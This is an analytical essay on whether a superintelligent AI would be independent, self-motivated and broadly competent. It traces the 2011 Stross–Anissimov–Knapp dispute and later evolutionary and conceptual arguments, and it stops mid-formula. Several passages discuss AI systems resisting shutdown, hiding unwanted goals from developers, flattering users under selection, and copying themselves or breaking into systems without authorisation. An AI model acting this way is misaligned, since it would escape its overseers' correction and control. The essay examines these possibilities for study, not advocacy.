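# Whether a superintelligent AI would be independent, self-motivated and well-rounded

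## The dispute of 2011 and the three traits it named

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Writers on artificial intelligence have long argued about whether people will ever build one. They have also argued about whether it would act without human direction, whether it would have goals that nobody gave it, and whether it would be good at nearly everything or only at the things computers have always been good at. The answers matter because many of these writers predict an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems and each round makes the next one faster or larger.

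In June 2011 several bloggers argued over that prediction. One of them summarised the sceptics' view that even a machine of human or greater intelligence would be "neither independent nor self-motivated nor sufficiently well-rounded", so no intelligence explosion would follow.

### The singularity and the intelligence explosion

The bloggers were arguing about "the singularity", a word with several meanings. Bill Garthright's blog post *Three arguments against the singularity* (2011), named after the essay it discusses, quotes two of them. The mathematician John von Neumann spoke of technical progress in general accelerating until human affairs could no longer go on as before. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge was talking about minds, and predicted in 1993 that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly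 after.

By 2011 the meaning of "singularity" had narrowed further. Kyle Munkittrick, who covered the dispute in a blog at Discover, defined it as the event in which an AI reaches human level and then builds a more intelligent AI, which builds another, so that intelligence grows exponentially. This event is also called the intelligence explosion. A Singularitarian is someone who expects people to create superintelligence and thinks they should act to make its arrival go well.

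Salamon (2011), of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the central organisation on the Singularitarian side, described the mechanism a few months before the quarrel. Digital minds can multiply until they fill the available hardware, and developers can edit and test an AI as quickly as other software. Once an AI is better at designing AI than the team that built it, a feedback loop may start, because each improvement also makes the AI better at improving itself. In Salamon's sketch, the digital minds spread through purchase or hacking, and hacking requires either a machine that acts on its own or an owner who orders it to hack. Salamon therefore already relies on some of the traits that the sceptics would deny.

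In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, Nielsen splits Vinge's argument into three steps: people build machines of at least human intelligence, those machines rapidly raise their own intelligence, and the world changes beyond recognition. He thinks a reasonable person could assign the first step any probability between 0.1 and 0.9. He would have a hard time taking seriously someone who said 0.01, because so low a figure would require an insight into human thought that he believes nobody yet has. The essay that began the dispute of 2011 argues against the first step, whereas the phrase about the three traits is an objection to the second step that applies even if the first is granted.

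### Stross's essay

The science fiction writer Charles Stross wrote "Three arguments against the singularity" to correct some readers who had taken him for a believer in the singularity because of his novel *Accelerando*. The essay was out by 22 June 2011, when Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) drew attention to it. CodeProject's *Three arguments against the singularity* carries the text with readers' comments. One of the essay's three subjects is superintelligent AI. The other two, copying human minds into software and the idea that we already live in a simulation, have little to do with the traits of an AI.

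Stross says he cannot prove that an AI will never bootstrap itself to enormous power, so he offers a guess about how likely it is. He argues that human-equivalent AI would have to come before superintelligence. Human intelligence emerges from human physiology, and it survived evolution because it helped a primate survive and reproduce. What helped a primate is of little use to a machine, or to people who have spent time and money on a machine and want work out of it. Developers will therefore leave much of it out, including the need for sleep, laziness, emotional instability and "motivations of its own". He concludes that human-equivalent AI is unlikely, and so is superintelligence.

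Stross does not want, for example, a self-driving car that argues about the destination or a robot housekeeper that spends the day watching sport. He also argues that if a piece of software were conscious, switching it off might be something like murder, and that a society that took this seriously might restrict research on conscious software as tightly as it restricts destructive research on human embryos.

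He also describes a way around the ethical problem that he credits to the writer Karl Schroeder. Some people with neurological damage project their sense of identity onto an external object. An AI might similarly attach its sense of self to the human it serves, so that it perceives that person's needs as its own and has no competing interests. Stross thinks such a machine would be very unlikely to try to raise its own intelligence. Garthright objected that the machine and its owner may disagree about what the owner needs, and somebody then has to decide, so even a machine with no selfish motive could overrule its owner.

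Stross expects machines that sense and respond to our needs, with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain". He gives two reasons. The first is a claim about the origin of human intelligence, which he uses to argue that a machine equivalent is unlikely. The second is a forecast that buyers and developers will not want machines with motives. The forecast is the one that bears on self-motivation, and it could be right even if the claim about origins gives no reason to doubt that machines can match us.

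In the comment thread, one of Stross's readers pointed out the gap in the claim about origins. Stross had asked whether self-improving AI was possible on a human template, not whether it was possible in general. The reader also suspected that self-improvement was much harder than it sounds, because the system would have to change itself quickly without breaking and without a model to copy. Stross agreed, but his answer still concerned the human template. He said evolution may have fitted the human brain so closely to its original purpose that nobody can easily adjust it.

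### The replies

Michael Anissimov of the Singularity Institute answered first. Futurismic's *Zingback! Anissimov vs Stross* (2009) records an earlier clash between the two, in which Anissimov argued that intelligence is by nature something people can engineer and enhance, and that early forms of the technologies for doing so already existed. In 2011, according to Futurismic's *Singularity beef, day 2* (2011), he expressed surprise that a non-religious thinker would believe human-level AI is impossible. In a 2008 literature search, he had found few academic arguments for that view beyond those of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and critics of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Anissimov overstated Stross's position, since Stross had only called human-equivalent AI unlikely and had said he had no proof.

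Another passage of Anissimov's reply, quoted in The New Atlantis, a journal hostile to the Singularitarian programme, matters more for the three traits. Responding to the remark about machines that do not try to bootstrap themselves, he wrote that he and his colleagues wanted AIs that do: "Just because you don't want it doesn't mean that we won't build it." He added that if one country shut the work down, they would move to another. This is quite an effective answer to Stross's forecast that nobody will want such AIs, because Anissimov says that he and his colleagues do. It doesn't settle whether people who want them would have the means to build them.

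Alex Knapp then discussed both posts in a Forbes article. Futurismic, a science fiction webzine that followed the quarrel day by day, classed his position as "neurological exceptionalism", the view that human consciousness arises from having a human body and is too complex for hardware alone to reproduce. Goertzel, an AI researcher, replied in the comments, and Anissimov replied on his own site by discussing Bayesian models of the brain, which treat thinking as updating probabilities based on evidence. The argument became heated over Knapp's use of the phrase "magical thinking", for which he apologised.

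Futurismic's *Singularity linkage* preserves a later exchange in which Anissimov argued that people reason badly. He said they constantly break the rules of probability because they inherited rough mental shortcuts that were good enough to keep their ancestors alive, and they treat very rare events such as fatal plane crashes as though they were thousands of times more likely. An AI, he argued, could be built to follow those rules. Knapp answered in the comments that nobody knows how the brain produces general intelligence, and that without knowing the underlying principles, the chance of designing an artificial version is small. He added that if Anissimov meant only that computers would complement human intelligence by becoming good at what humans do badly, then he, Knapp, had been saying that all along.

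Knapp's point about ignorance also weakens his own case. If nobody understands general intelligence well enough to design it, then nobody can say with confidence which motives a designed version would lack. Even if Anissimov's point about probability is entirely right, it concerns how well a machine reasons, and a machine could reason flawlessly yet do nothing until someone asks it a question.

The molecular biologist Athena Andreadis also joined the dispute by republishing a 2009 essay. She argued that large parts of the brain process signals from the body and the environment, and that a brain without those signals misjudges things to the point of hallucination, as happens in people with phantom limb pain. Futurismic presents the essay as a case against reproducing consciousness on anything but biology. Her argument counts against copying a particular human mind into a computer, but it applies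 much less to a machine that never had a body.

### Whose words they are

Munkittrick's post came late in the dispute. A shortened version at IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, is dated 28 June 2011. He reduced the quarrel to three moves. First, Stross says that human intelligence is embodied, self-interested and evolved, and that AI "will not/cannot/should not" mirror it. Second, Anissimov and Goertzel reply that human-level general intelligence need not work like human intelligence or arise in the same way. Third, the sceptics answer with two arguments. The economist Robin Hanson objects that "intelligence" is a vague catch-all. Stross had linked to this argument, as Hanson noted in *Stross on Singularity* on Overcoming Bias. Knapp, citing examples such as chess teams of humans and computers, holds that an AI at or above human level would still lack independence,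 self-motivation and sufficient range.

Munkittrick's phrase is a paraphrase. He introduces his summary with "To paraphrase and summarize" and puts no quotation marks around the three traits. He attributes the idea to Knapp, but the exact words may not be Knapp's, so no interpretation of Knapp should depend on the word "sufficiently". The paraphrase fits Knapp's comment about computers as a complement to human intelligence. It also fits Stross's serving hand, though Stross was arguing that human-equivalent AI is unlikely, and the paraphrase begins by supposing that it exists.

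Munkittrick also did not distinguish between three claims that need different evidence. The first is that AI cannot mirror human intelligence, which is a claim about what is possible. The second is a prediction that it will not, and the third is advice that it should not. Stross's domestic examples mostly support the prediction, and his worry about conscious software supports the advice.

Munkittrick thought both camps had left people out. He expected human minds and computers to merge gradually, with a human at the centre supplying the creativity, ethical decisions and self-interest, so the machine would not need motives of its own.

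### The three traits

Independence means acting without human direction, which can mean either completing an assigned task without help or going beyond one's instructions. A plumber who repairs your boiler unsupervised is independent in the first sense. If he also reroutes the neighbour's pipes because he thinks the building would be better for it, he is independent in the second sense, which customers don't want. Discussions of AI often use the same word for both, so people take evidence that a machine can work unaided for hours as evidence that it would disobey.

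Self-motivation means starting or continuing action because of goals that the current user or task did not supply. Someone who practises the piano every evening, with no teacher and no concert to prepare for, is self-motivated. A plumber who spends all day on your boiler because you asked him to is independent but not self-motivated in this sense. The goals can still have outside origins. Human motives come from evolution and upbringing, and people still count them as their own. A machine would also meet the definition if its developers had trained it to seek some outcome and it kept seeking that outcome when a user had asked for something else.

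Breadth, or being "well-rounded" in the terms of the 2011 dispute, means competence at many different kinds of task. An ordinary adult can cook a meal, fill in a tax form, calm a crying child and find the way home from an unfamiliar station. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic but can do none of these things.

A person or animal can have some of these traits without the others. A cat is independent and self-motivated but has a narrow range of skills. A good reference librarian has broad knowledge but waits for a question before starting work. So evidence that a machine has one trait is not evidence that it has the others, unless someone gives a reason to link them.

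### Why their absence might prevent an explosion

Munkittrick's paraphrase connects the missing traits to the absence of an intelligence explosion only with the words "as a result," but the steps in between are easy to reconstruct. In an explosion, each AI system has to produce a better one. Someone or something must decide to begin each round, do the work, and be competent at every part of it, from devising new methods to testing the result. A machine with no motives would not begin, one without independence would stop and wait for a person, and one that was not well-rounded would reach a part of the work it could not do.

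To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one round of AI design takes ten months, nine of them spent on work that the machine can do and one on work that only people can do. If the machine becomes ten times faster, the round takes 1.9 months. If it becomes a thousand times faster, the round still takes slightly more than one month. The overall speed-up stays below tenfold, however intelligent the machine becomes, because the human work still takes a month. In general, if people must do a fraction *h* of the work at their old pace, the speed-up stays below 1/*h*.

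So a lack of breadth or independence could hold back an explosion, at least while humans still have to do the same share of the work. The case for requiring self-motivation is much weaker, because people can supply the motive. A company could instruct its AI system to build a better one and pass the same instruction on to it. Anissimov had in effect said that his side would give that instruction. The system also needs only enough breadth to cover everything that goes into designing AI, and could still be hopeless at cooking or comforting children. As for independence, it only needs to be able to finish its task unaided. Whether it would act outside its instructions affects whether people would keep control of an explosion, not whether one would occur.

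### Agents, language models and reinforcement learning

Discussions of the later evidence on the three traits constantly use a few terms that hardly came up in the dispute. An agent is a system that chooses actions over many steps to bring about some outcome. A chess program is an agent that acts only within a game, while a program that books a whole trip, and changes the hotel if the flight is rescheduled, is an agent with a wider range of actions. A tool AI, by contrast, answers or advises when asked and does not itself act on the world. Stross's serving hand doesn't fit neatly into either category. A robot housekeeper has to act over many steps, but Stross wants all of its purposes to come from the household.

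A language model is a program that developers train to predict text. During training it repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a passage, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers to make the right fragment more probable. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and use software tools. On its own, the model behaves much like a tool AI, taking in text and producing text. Developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. Another program carries out each action the model writes, such as a web search or a computer command, and feeds the result back as new text for the model to continue. The same model can therefore be used as a tool or as an agent, which makes it hard to say once and for all whether "the AI" is independent.

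Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving its behaviour a numerical score, called a reward, and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers choose the scoring rule, but the system may pick up habits they did not intend because those habits happen to score well. This matters for self-motivation because a system could acquire lasting goals this way even if intelligence does not by nature produce them and its builders did not want them.

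### Four things "follows from intelligence" could mean

People on both sides of such disputes tend to ask whether independence or self-motivation "follows from" intelligence, a phrase that can mean at least four things.

- The trait is part of the concept, so that we would not call a system intelligent without it. Munkittrick came close to this when he defined intelligence as the ability to analyse a situation, determine a problem, develop a solution and execute it. On that definition a system that never finds its own problems or carries out its own solutions falls short by the meaning of the word.
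- Any capable agent with goals would acquire the trait, because the trait helps with almost any goal. A system that wants to finish a long task has a reason to keep itself running until the task is done, whatever the task is. This is a claim about agents that already have goals, and it gives a system without goals no reason to do anything.
- Training produces the trait as a by-product. Nobody asked for it and the concept does not contain it, but the procedures that make systems capable also happen to make them persistent, say, or inclined to take the initiative.
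- People will build the trait in, because they want it or can sell it. Intelligence then makes the trait possible or useful, and human decisions do the rest.

These claims can be true or false independently, and they require different evidence. How people use the word "intelligent" is relevant to the claim about the concept, but not to what a company will sell next year. We can look for a proof of the claim about agents with goals, or a counterexample to it. To find out what training does, we have to train systems and observe the results. If people build the trait in, there will be evidence of it in their products, budgets and laws.

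Some of Stross's readers were already mixing them. One described the traditional answer to his argument, that perhaps consciousness and volition are "required for (or entailed in)" something we want, such as understanding language, taking hints, driving a car or playing chess. Saying that understanding language entails volition is a claim about concepts, while saying that it requires volition means that engineers who built a machine that understands language would end up giving it volition, even if the concept of understanding doesn't include it. The reader thought either version increasingly unlikely, since machines had already done half of that list without consciousness. Another reader had a much simpler reason to expect self-regarding machines. He could name half a dozen people, himself included, who would build one tomorrow if they could.

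### What the Singularitarian reply answers

According to Munkittrick's summary, Anissimov and Goertzel replied that general intelligence need not work or arise as human intelligence did. This is a good reply to the claim about origins in Stross's essay. Stross argues that a machine equivalent of human intelligence is unlikely because human intelligence came with a body, a set of interests and an evolutionary history. His argument assumes that a machine must reach our level by something like our route, and he gives little support for that assumption. Without it, these facts about human intelligence barely change the prospects of AI.

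But the same reply rules out an argument Singularitarians might have wanted to keep, that a superintelligence would have the three traits because humans do. Humans are the clearest example we have of general intelligence combined with independence, strong motives and wide competence, but if machine intelligence may be very unlike ours, we cannot infer its traits from ours. A superintelligence might be driven and wide-ranging, or it might equally be an enormously capable calculator or a more intelligent version of Stross's serving hand.

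Breadth is a special case because Singularitarians commonly include it in their definitions. *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2* reserves the term AI for systems that match or exceed humans in virtually all domains of interest, which excludes narrow systems such as Watson, the IBM computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. If superintelligence is defined this way, it is necessarily well-rounded, and Knapp's doubt becomes a doubt about whether anyone will build a machine that meets the definition.

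No such definition covers self-motivation. In the finished version of that draft, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) treat the intelligence explosion as an outcome that many paths could lead to, and the draft expressly avoids assuming that intelligent machines would be conscious or would "understand" anything. This sensibly spares them a long philosophical quarrel, but they then cannot use consciousness to explain why a machine would have motives and need another explanation.

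Anissimov replied to Stross that his side wanted machines that try to improve themselves, which is a claim about what people will build. In another post, which Futurismic's *How I learned to stop worrying and love the Singularity* quotes, he wrote that powerful AI would have "no automatic reason to be friendly to us", and urged developers to design its goals carefully. Goertzel did not share the fear behind that advice. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), he had considered the institute's argument that a superhuman AI would probably have a design out of harmony with human values and would not keep humans around. He granted that the argument made sense if one accepted its premises, but he did not accept them. Anissimov and Goertzel both defended the possibility of superintelligence against Stross and Knapp, but they disagreed about what such a machine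 would be likely to want.

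## Evidence from evolution and living things

Several scientists have argued that a superintelligence would have only the goals people gave it. People fear death, compete for status and pile up resources because natural selection favoured ancestors who did these things. AI systems have no such ancestors, so these scientists see no reason to expect the same drives in them, however intelligent they become.

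Stross used the same history to doubt that human-equivalent AI would arrive, whereas the writers discussed here are willing to suppose that it has. Their conclusion is about self-motivation, and with it the kind of independence that means going beyond one's instructions.

### Intelligence without ambition

In *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science extract from his 2018 book, the psychologist Steven Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means of reaching a goal. He argues that the goal comes from elsewhere: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He says people who expect a brilliant machine to enslave us have confused beliefs with desires. In his account, intelligence and desires come together in humans because natural selection, a competitive process, built our brains. He notes that jet planes fly better than eagles, yet nobody expects them to seize our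 cattle. He adds that a designed machine could "just as easily" resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that barbecue themselves for people to eat.

The editor's introduction to Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes his remark that stories of AI doom "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Pinker attributes the behavior of despots and serial killers to hormone-sensitive circuits in one primate species.

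He is right that no amount of reasoning ability constitutes a desire. But in saying "just as easily" he claims more than that. The difference between means and goals shows that people could build either an obliging machine or a domineering one, but not how likely each is. That depends on how developers make the machine.

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, September 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, argue that intelligence, like horns and claws, helps an animal survive but does not make it want to survive. Evolution wired the survival instinct into even the simplest nervous systems. AI systems never went through natural selection, so Zador and LeCun think that a machine's intelligence can serve whatever goals we set.

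Zador and LeCun add that female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear dominance hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, but they live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun infer that dominance is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

This comparison is fair evidence that the drive for dominance varies among creatures of similar intelligence, but it doesn't show whether intelligence can exist without a drive for self-preservation. A female elephant with no interest in rank still runs from a fire, as does every other intelligent animal. A machine would need only the drive for self-preservation to resist people who wanted to switch it off.

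LeCun later made the same point about people, telling TIME in January 2024 that the smartest humans do not want to dominate the others. He included himself among the smart people who don't want to be anyone's boss. The interviewer answered that people who want to dominate end up in power, and that humans, not orangutans, are the dominant species. LeCun replied that we set the goals of AI systems, that it would be stupid to build in a drive to dominate, and that nobody would buy a system that had one.

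LeCun relied on the people he knows and a brief mention of world leaders, and offered no measurements. Even if intelligence and the wish to dominate are uncorrelated, the interviewer's worry remains, because a few ambitious individuals are enough to cause trouble. LeCun also compared humans only with each other, which is weak evidence about a mind far outside the human range.

Pinker and LeCun use biology to question breadth as well. Pinker describes intelligence as a collection of gadgets, each with the knowledge to solve one kind of problem. He says people have gadgets for finding food, charming mates and bringing up children, and a computer will have a different set. LeCun told TIME that human intelligence "is not general at all". He also estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10<sup>15</sup> bytes through the eyes, some 50 times the text used to train a large language model.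 He thinks most human knowledge comes from such experience and is never written down.

These are reasons to expect a machine's skills to be different from ours, but not to be few. In 2018 Pinker could call every AI system an idiot savant. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) is as sceptical as Pinker about machine motives, but he finds language models' answers almost indistinguishable from those of an intelligent person with "very deep and broad expertise".

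### Arguing from ourselves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, objects in general to inferring a machine's character from our own. He pictures a map of all possible minds, where human minds occupy one tiny spot because they share a brain design. The rest of biological life takes up only a little more room, and an AI could be almost anywhere else on the map.

Like the Singularitarian reply to Stross, this counts against people who expect a machine to share human traits. It counts equally against anyone who argues that a machine must lack our drives because it lacks our history, since very different things can acquire the same trait in different ways. Pinker's jet plane can fly like an eagle even though it never evolved, but it doesn't share the eagle's taste for livestock. So we need to know whether self-preservation is more like flight, which engineers achieved in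 their own way, or more like the taste for livestock, which they had no reason to include.

The argument from natural selection answers this only if we add the premise that nothing else can produce a drive. In Edge's *The Values Of Artificial Intelligence*, a contributor comes close to accepting that premise, doubting that "anything less than a fully Darwinian process" could give a creature our kind of autonomy. The philosopher Maarten Boudry is more careful in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). He calls Darwinian selection a proven source of selfish creatures, in computers as well as in living things, and says the rival explanation rests on contested assumptions.

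An AI's drives might also come from instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep itself running. LeCun has debated this idea with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It remains contested, but the biological evidence does not rule it out.

Language models have another possible source, because they learn from text that evolved creatures wrote. Human writing is full of people pleading for their lives and scheming for promotion. Heylighen thinks that a model mostly learns decency from it, since authors write what their readers find acceptable, and he considers it highly unlikely that the texts include plans for murder or for overthrowing an elected government. But crime novels and history books contain many such plans, and Heylighen notes in the same paper that history is full of coups and poisonings. Most authors may condemn these acts, but a model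 trained on their books also learns from the plots they describe.

### Must a system maintain itself to have goals?

On one view drawn from theories of life, only a system that has to maintain itself has goals of its own, and whatever goals a machine picks up from training remain somebody else's. If this is right, all these other sources can be dismissed. Heylighen, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, gives the argument in full.

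Heylighen begins with autopoiesis (Greek for "self-production"), the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's term for what living things do. An organism constantly rebuilds its own parts, which takes a steady supply of food and energy, and it dies if the process stops. Events can therefore be good or bad for an organism, but not for a river. A thirsty animal will travel a long way for water, while a river that is drying up does nothing to find more. He traces all value to the difference between what sustains self-production and what threatens it.

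Natural selection gives organisms internal mechanisms that take the place of death in eliminating harmful behavior. Donald T. Campbell, the founder of evolutionary epistemology, called these vicarious selectors. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. More advanced selectors act earlier, so an animal that can imagine a bush's thorns need not step into them. In humans, these selectors support the conscious choice of goals.

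An AI system, by contrast, produces answers for people. If the electricity failed, it would stop and do nothing to restore the supply. Heylighen concludes that current systems have "acquired preferences" rather than "inherent values", and that we need not worry that they will want to enslave or exterminate us.

Functionalists reply that whether a system has a goal depends on how it works, not on what it is made of or who supplies its electricity. Surprisingly, they can use Pinker's definition of purpose. In his essay on tech prophecy, he explains purpose as control, in which a system compares the present state of the world with a goal state and acts to reduce the difference. On that account, a thermostat has a very small purpose, and a machine could have a large one without eating, ageing or dying.

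*Self-Concern Across Scales* acknowledges that AI agents with bodies do not die or pass on mutations, and that programmers choose what counts as fitness when they simulate evolution. It still denies that an account of intelligence based on adaptation places "any actual biological requirements on AI", because a machine need not go through the same processes as a living thing.

The two sides disagree partly about what counts as a system's own goal. Suppose developers train an AI system to protect a company's files, and it keeps protecting them after a user tells it to delete some. Heylighen would call this an acquired preference, but the system is still self-motivated, since the goal did not come from the user. Whether a system must maintain itself may matter a great deal to whether it can suffer, which Heylighen also says language models cannot do, but it matters much less to how the system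 will behave.

Heylighen's theory is also more compatible with machine drives than his conclusion suggests. He describes reinforcement learning as a form of vicarious selection, so the mechanism that gave animals their values has a counterpart in AI training. He is right that a language model is active only while it processes an input, but the loop that turns a model into an agent keeps supplying new inputs.

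### Selection by developers and markets

AI systems are still subject to some selection, because developers copy what works and drop the rest. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, based his 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* on this idea. He used the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, the variations affect survival and reproduction, and offspring inherit them. AI systems differ from one another, companies keep the more successful ones, and later versions inherit their features.

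Hendrycks expects AI to be selfish because natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures. He thinks competition will push companies and governments to adopt the most effective agents they can get, and he predicts that these agents "will tend to be deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints" (quoted in Boudry 2025, *The Selfish Machine*).

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the academic paper behind that essay, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions but reject what Hendrycks infers from them. The conditions can be met whoever or whatever does the selecting. Dogs meet all three, yet people have bred many of them for meekness and killed the ones that attacked humans. Selfishness typically comes from blind selection, where nobody chooses. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical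 importance in biology. That may be so, but the difference matters in practice because it affects how selfish the resulting animals are likely to be.

Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats evolutionary processes as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. AI development differs greatly from the standard biological case. Developers take features from unrelated systems, so lines of descent merge, and they sometimes replace a whole design where biological evolution would make a small change. Above all, they have some idea of what a change will do before they make it.

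Boudry and Friederich's test for domestication is who controls reproduction. House cats only partly meet it, since most choose their own mates. GPT-4 meets it because it did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself. Even an AI system that took over the design of its successors would probably select them with foresight, which Boudry and Friederich consider no more blind than human breeding. They also warn that domesticated AI systems are not necessarily safe, since an army could breed them for lethality and keep full control of which ones it copied.

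Boudry and Friederich are right that Lewontin's conditions alone do not imply selfishness. But domestication is better evidence against selfishness than against self-motivation. Border collies are thoroughly domesticated, and shepherds prize them because they work at a distance and make their own decisions. They will also try to herd ducks and small children unprompted. Breeders wanted this drive, and the dogs have it even if their current owners don't want it. Developers who select AI systems for persistence on long tasks could similarly produce self-motivation without blind selection or selfishness.

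### Traits that breeders miss

Boudry expects markets to act much like breeders. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and leave airlines that neglect it. But a buyer may have no way to detect an unwanted motive in software, whereas passengers can tell when a plane has crashed.

In April 2026, a group of biologists and AI researchers warned in the journal PNAS that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research announced. They distinguished "breeder" settings, in which people control the process, from open "ecosystem" settings, in which nobody does. Boudry wrote a critical commentary, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that even breeding can go wrong, because people will be able to judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, and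 behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures.

In the 2026 essay *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that this is probably true and observes that dog breeders worked the same way for millennia without knowing any genetics. Their success is reassuring about typical behaviour, but Müller and colleagues were worried about rare exceptions, and dogs of gentle breeds do occasionally bite. A flaw in an AI model could also do more harm than one dog that bites, because a company may run the same model in a million places. Boudry also notes in the earlier essay that cattle still fight for their lives after thousands of years of breeding. AI systems have no wild ancestors, so they may have fewer such instincts to breed out, though language models do learn from the writings of humans, who have many.

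A highly intelligent system might also work out what its developers were selecting for and hide its other traits. Boudry and Friederich reply that this explanation of selfishness is close to circular, since the system must already be selfish to have such a secret. They add that a truly Darwinian explanation would require many generations, each slightly more selfish than the last, without the developers ever reacting effectively. They are right that concealment cannot create the first motive, but that motive need not be selfish. A system with any goal its developers would want to remove, even an excessive concern for the company's files, would have a reason to hide it.

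In his 2026 essay, Boudry denies that current AI systems have the kind of goals they would need to hide. He thinks the word "goal" covers both the drives of evolved creatures, which persist across situations and are tied to a sense of self, and the narrow, context-dependent targets of digital systems. Deception in nature serves an interest, even when the animal doesn't understand it. For example, a moth's false markings help spread its genes if they work. According to Boudry, a language model gains nothing by deceiving a user, because its future copies do not depend on the outcome, so its deception is only apparent.

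This is hard to reconcile with his own account of domestication. If developers keep and copy the systems whose behaviour they like, then whether a system is copied does depend on the impression it makes, and one that only seems honest may be copied as often as an honest one. Heylighen, who agrees with Boudry that AI systems lack selfish drives, expects selection for usefulness to produce flattery, a mild case of telling people what they want to hear.

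Boudry also quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which replied to a similar sceptic that people inside the leading AI companies talk about their systems' motivations because such talk is "useful and predictive". Boudry complains that the group treats this as the only way to make sense of what AI systems do. But if talk of motives predicts behaviour well, people who want to predict what a system will do have good reason to use it, even if there are other ways. Some of Boudry's readers objected that agents already pursue goals for stretches of time, and pointed to the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

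The two camps agree that AI systems could become ruthless if people no longer controlled their breeding. Müller and colleagues cite reports of AI systems copying themselves without explicit prompting, and of systems exploiting weaknesses in their host computers to make unauthorised copies. They accept that evolution did not cause this. But if such copies began to vary and compete where nobody controlled them, blind selection could begin. Boudry, who supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, agrees that this could produce the machines Hendrycks fears. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have a measurable test of when a system has become evolvable enough to need such controls. Zador and LeCun's claim that AI never evolved is about the past, and people could still let it evolve.

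### How far the biology reaches

Living things give good reason to think that human drives are not a necessary part of intelligence. A bacterium has little or no intelligence, yet it swims away from poison. A honeybee dies defending its hive, and human parents risk their lives for their children. Natural selection explains both the drive to survive and these exceptions to it, and the explanation doesn't depend on how intelligent the animal is. An engineer who reproduced the intelligence would have no obvious need to reproduce the drives.

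None of this shows that machines will lack drives. Biologists have only studied intelligence in animals produced by natural selection. A machine might acquire a lasting goal from its training rewards, human writing, its developers' preferences or reasoning about some other goal, and we cannot learn how often that will happen by studying elephants or primates.

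## Conceptual arguments about what intelligence includes

Biological evidence doesn't settle how often an intelligent machine would acquire drives of its own. Philosophers and computer scientists have instead asked what "intelligence" means. If the word covers independence, self-motivation or breadth, then the sceptics of 2011 contradicted themselves when they imagined a highly intelligent machine without these traits.

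### Doing only what we order

The oldest version of the argument is about independence and comes from the English mathematician Ada Lovelace. In her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, she wrote that the engine could not originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

Alan Turing answered Lovelace in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He wrote that machines often surprised him, usually because he had predicted their behavior too hastily. He thought people overlook this because they assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. He also doubted that humans would pass Lovelace's test of originality, since nobody can be sure that their own original work did not grow out of what they were taught. He proposed building a program like a child's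 mind and educating it, and he expected that its teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside it.

The surprises Turing described show that a machine can do things its programmer did not foresee, but not that it can act for reasons of its own, since the weather also surprises people and has no reasons.

In 1960 two men took up the question in the journal *Science*. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned that machines could act in ways their makers did not intend. One of his examples was a program, written by Arthur Samuel of IBM, that had learned from practice to play draughts better than Samuel did. Wiener feared that a machine might work so fast that people would notice a mistake too late to stop it, so he argued that they had to be sure the purpose they put into the machine was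 the one they really wanted.

Samuel replied that a machine is not a genie and has no will. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer supplied. He accepted that programs might one day change those rules, or even design better machines, but only after someone had told them how.

This doesn't answer Wiener, whose argument didn't require the machine to have a will. Suppose someone orders a gardening robot to keep a lawn free of leaves, and it cuts down the trees. The robot has done something its owner didn't want while pursuing only the purpose he gave it. Samuel's account of where intentions come from is also dated, since nobody writes the rules by which a language model picks its next word.

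### A formula for intelligence

Lovelace, Wiener and Samuel argued about what machines can do but did not define intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and summarized them in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then expressed this definition mathematically.

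In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, and the coins are both the observation and the reward. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess "one" every time. If they are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

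An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every possible environment, with more weight on the simple ones:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

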